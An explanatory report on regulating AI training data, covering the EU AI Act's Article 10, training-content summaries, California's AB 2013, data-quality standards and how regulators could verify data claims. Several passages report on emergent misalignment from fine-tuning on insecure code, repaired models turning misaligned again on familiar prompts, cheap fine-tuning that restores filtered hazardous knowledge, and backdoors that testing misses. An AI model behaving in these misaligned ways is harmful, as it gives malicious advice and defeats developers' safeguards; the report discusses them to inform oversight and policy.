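If a test finds a problem, repairing the model can take little data. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored good behaviour in a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. But Clarke and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which models fine-tuned on harmless data behaved well on ordinary prompts but became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the original bad data. A developer who repairs a model this way needs to test it again with prompts like those in the suspect data, which requires knowing what data the model was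 trained on.

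## Laws and standards for training data

Finding the cause of a fault in a model often requires knowing what data it was trained on, which few developers disclose voluntarily. The European Union and California now require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will also set standards for training data, though only for certain systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed these standards.

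### Article 10 and high-risk systems

Article 10 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a guide by the law firm White & Case, lists the main areas, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices also counts as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text with the 2026 amendments, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to have suitable practices for managing training, validation and test data. These practices must cover where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and how the data is labelled and cleaned. Developers must also check for biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination, and identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them.

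Developers must also formulate their assumptions about what the data measures. This requirement is relevant to the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, whose developers used the cost of care as a measure of illness. Writing that assumption down would not have corrected it, but would have let an auditor question it.

Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It gives no numbers and doesn't specify which of the meanings of "representative" described earlier applies. But it ties the standard to the system's intended purpose and the groups it will be used on, which suggests that developers need enough data for the system to work on each group. On that reading, if a hospital's model needed more photographs from a small group, matching that group's share of patients would not be enough. Developers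 must also take account of the setting, so photographs from clean clinics might not be suitable for a model meant for dusty ones.

### Sensitive data for bias checks

To test whether a system works equally well for different ethnic groups, a developer needs to know people's ethnicity. EU privacy law treats this as a special category of data, along with health and political opinions, and tightly restricts its use.

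The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. It originally covered only developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. They may process sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary, and they must:

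- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- protect the data, for instance by replacing names with codes, and control and document access
- keep other parties from accessing it
- delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- record why they needed it

In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities asked for the strict-necessity test and strong safeguards to stay, according to the National Law Review. But under these safeguards, a developer that deletes the data after correcting a bias cannot repeat the same bias test on the next version, and the ban on access by other parties makes it hard for an outside auditor to check the result.

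### What applies in December 2026

The EU postponed Article 10 because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would rely on were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content, for models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Summary of training content, for older models | 2 August 2027 | Not yet due |
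| Permission to use sensitive data for bias checks | July 2026 | Available |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In force |
| Article 10, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Article 10, high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 | Not yet in force |

Article 10 won't apply to a system put on the market before those dates unless its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a diagnostic device in July 2028 could keep selling the same model for years without meeting the data requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. The Commission can also limit Article 10's requirements for products whose safety laws give equivalent protection.

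The ban that took effect on 2 December is relevant to problems like those in LAION-5B. It covers systems intended to produce the illegal images. It also covers systems whose training or design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The regulation's preamble lists data cleaning as a possible measure, along with refusal training, output filters and limits on use. The EU therefore leaves the choice between data work and later fixes to providers, as long as the measures work.

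The second part of the ban applies only if people can get the images "without requiring significant technical modification". For an open-weight model, deleting a separate filter from the code probably would not count as significant, whereas retraining the model might. If courts read the clause that way, developers who release weights will have a stronger reason to clean the training data, because that protection remains even if someone deletes the filter.

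### Summaries of training content

The duty that already applies to language models is to publish a summary of their training data. It covers general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-weight ones, and all stages of training. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which asks for different amounts of detail depending on the source:

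- **Public datasets:** the name of each large one and a link to it. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text or images, used for the model.
- **Scraped websites:** the crawlers used, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list fewer.
- **Licensed data:** whether there is any, and its type.
- **Other private datasets:** names only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
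- **Users' data:** whether the provider trained on it, and which services it came from.
- **Synthetic data:** which AI models produced it.

Providers must also describe how they removed illegal content. The Commission mainly wants the summaries to help people enforce their rights, especially over copyright and personal data, but it also hopes researchers will use them to study risks.

The template would help in a case like LAION-5B, because a developer that relied on that collection would have to name it, and investigators could then search it. The question about synthetic data is also useful, since the model that wrote an example can matter more than the example's content. But the template doesn't cover what instructions that model was given or what bad behaviour its developers had seen in it.

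The summaries are much too coarse to show whether a model learned dangerous knowledge. A provider reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. If a model's public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens, any of them under 300 billion tokens needs only a general description. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to restore filtered knowledge came to about 150 million tokens, one two-thousandth of that threshold.

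The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can check that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a model was trained on particular content. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How well providers have complied

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries of training content in January 2026. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models since the template for these summaries came out. They found only five documents to assess, including one for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not labelled as a legal summary.

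Each document was graded on 242 points, with more weight given to the important ones. The summary for Apertus, the Swiss open model, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Phi-4's document got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Its answer to a question about whether public data was used to train the model was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

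The search took place more than six months before the AI Office could fine anyone, so the big companies may have published summaries since. The grades also measure how well a provider filled in the form, not how much the public learned or how good the data was. Bria, an image-generation company, got a B+ and an A for a summary in which it reported training only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data.

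### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians and released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Their developers have to post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on their websites. The summary covers the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, how the developer cleaned them, and when the data was collected. It also has to disclose whether the datasets include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law itself sets no penalty.

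Because a high-level summary is enough, developers can comply without revealing much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the broad categories mentioned earlier. The law does not require them to name individual web pages or measure how well their filters worked.

xAI objected even to this and sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak, in violation of the US Constitution. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Disclosure laws in general face this difficulty, because the details that would let outsiders judge a dataset, such as its exact sources and proportions, are also the ones competitors would most like to have. The Commission's template leaves out the exact mix of sources for this reason.

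### A standard for data quality

Legal provisions such as Article 10 of the AI Act state aims, and technical standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so the delay in writing these standards held up the law.

The international standard ISO/IEC 5259-3, published in 2024, sets requirements for managing the quality of data used in machine learning. To meet them, an organisation has to decide what quality it needs for a given purpose, make people responsible for it, choose measures, and check the data from planning and collection through to disposal. It then has to correct problems, keep records and improve the process. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 5259-2, provides measures for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and representativeness.

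For the eye disease model, this would mean specifying which cameras and conditions the photographs had to cover, then checking that they did. But the organisation sets its own targets, so a developer could follow the process carefully and still measure the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness.

### The case for governing data instead of models

Some rules for advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as 10^25 calculations in the EU. Gupta and colleagues argue that training compute is a poor guide to risk, because a small model with the right data can outperform a large one. In a test of picking out objects in images, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 and one with 3 billion scored 73.4.

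This shows only that specialised models can be good at narrow tasks, but some dangers require no broader ability. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied had at most 3 billion parameters, and a rule aimed at the largest language models would probably not cover them.

Gupta and colleagues also point out that countries already have laws on personal information, classified documents and child sexual abuse material. Regulators could apply these laws to training data without having to define a dangerous model, and could act before a developer spends money on training. This works well for material that is already illegal or restricted, but less well for published virology, which anyone may lawfully read. The researchers acknowledge that their case would need revisiting if models learned to generalise from very little data.

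Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of responsibility. When a model misbehaves, companies and laws tend to describe it as having "gone rogue". Singhal argues that the model's judgment comes from the people who produced its training data, those who ranked its answers and those who wrote its principles. Others set the thresholds that determine which safeguards it gets. Treating the model as solely responsible for a failure hides the roles of all these people and leads developers to respond by adding another safeguard to the model.

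Singhal therefore wants governments to "govern the data before the model", with rules on what data developers may accumulate and train on, and for what purposes. Developers would state before training which sources they were combining and what the effects might be. Developers that stayed closed would have to prove that their model had not caused a reported harm. As evidence that data can defeat safeguards, Singhal cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

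People can be held responsible for both data and models, so the argument makes a better case for regulating data than for giving it priority. The fine-tuning example also shows a problem with enforcing the proposal. Singhal accepts that data is hard to police because people can easily copy it and, increasingly, synthesise it, and suggests looking for violations at the scale of frontier training, where the computing is detectable. But fine-tuning on a small dataset uses very little computing. Maiwald and colleagues restored filtered abilities for less than $100, a purchase too small for any regulator to spot.

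Data rules may also favour large companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and licences. The template adds to this advantage by requiring less disclosure for licensed data than for scraped data. However, the EU asks small companies for shorter lists of websites, and the early summaries came mostly from small or open projects. So far, large companies seem to have gained more from waiting than from complying.

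### Restricting hazardous biological data

The case for controlling data is strongest for a small amount of material that few people need. In February 2026, researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that governments sort biological data into "Biosecurity Data Levels", similar to laboratory safety levels. Most data would remain open, but only approved users could work with the most hazardous kinds, such as measurements of how particular mutations make a virus spread more easily.

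Such a rule would apply to whoever holds the data, so it would not depend on every model developer filtering it. It would also address the main weakness of filtering, which is that an attacker can download the data that a developer left out.

But governments can't recall data that is already public, such as most of the sequences in the protein experiments. Restrictions would be most effective for unpublished laboratory measurements. They would also slow some vaccine research. Someone would have to grade new data before its makers shared it, when its dangers may be unclear.

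### How a regulator could check a claim

A developer might claim that it trained on a certain dataset, that it did not, or that it filtered its data well. Some of these claims are harder to check than others.

People outside the developer can find evidence that a model was trained on a dataset. With dataset inference, an investigator compares how well the model predicts the suspect text with how well it predicts similar text that could not have been in its training data. If it consistently predicts the suspect text better, that suggests it was trained on that text. Data owners can also plant canary tokens, unusual strings that a model would be very unlikely to produce unless it had been trained on them. Singhal recommends both methods because they don't depend on the developer's word, but notes that neither proves compliance.

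A failed search proves little, because a model can learn from a document without memorising it, and the developer may have paraphrased the text before training. An inspector needs the developer's records to check that a dataset was absent. The 2026 amendments help with this for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, by letting the AI Office enter premises, examine and copy data, and order the company to retain it.

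Inspectors would still need to know that the data they saw was the data the developer used. In 2023, Dami Choi and others proposed that the developer record a cryptographic fingerprint of the data and save copies of the model during training. An inspector could then rerun a short stretch of training and check whether it leads from one saved copy to the next. This would make it much harder to hide a data source, but the inspector would need access to the data, the code and considerable computing power.

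Claims about filtering are even harder to verify. An inspector can draw a random sample of the data and count what the filter missed, but dangerous documents are so rare that the sample would have to be enormous. If one document in a million is dangerous, a sample of a million has about a 37% chance of containing none. Fine-tuning tests would help only if the developer also had a version of the model trained on unfiltered data for comparison.

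Regulators could avoid part of the problem by testing the finished system. In *Data-Centric Governance*, McGregor and Hostetler (2023) propose turning requirements such as fairness into test datasets that the developer never sees. Independent bodies would hold the datasets and run the tests, much as Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical goods. Such testing is probably more useful than inspecting training data when the concern is unequal performance, because it measures the harm directly. However, it would not reveal a backdoor or show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or merely refuses to use it.

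### Whether the rules have made systems safer

No study has shown that these laws have reduced harm, and it is too early to tell for most of them. Article 10 doesn't apply yet, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers over training summaries for only four months. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed documents, not models. Singhal leaves open whether existing safety measures are effective and doesn't test the proposed replacements.

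A company could comply fully and still publish an excellent summary of data that contains serious gaps, or document every step in building a system that fails some patients. The *Gender Shades* audits are more informative than proof of compliance because Raji and Buolamwini measured error rates before and after companies released new versions. No data law required those companies to improve.

The EU's timetable would allow a similar comparison. Researchers could measure how error rates across groups change in stand-alone high-risk systems after December 2027, and compare this with the change in AI products, which have until August 2028 to comply. They could also compare new systems with older ones that the law exempts. They would need to start measuring before the rules take effect.
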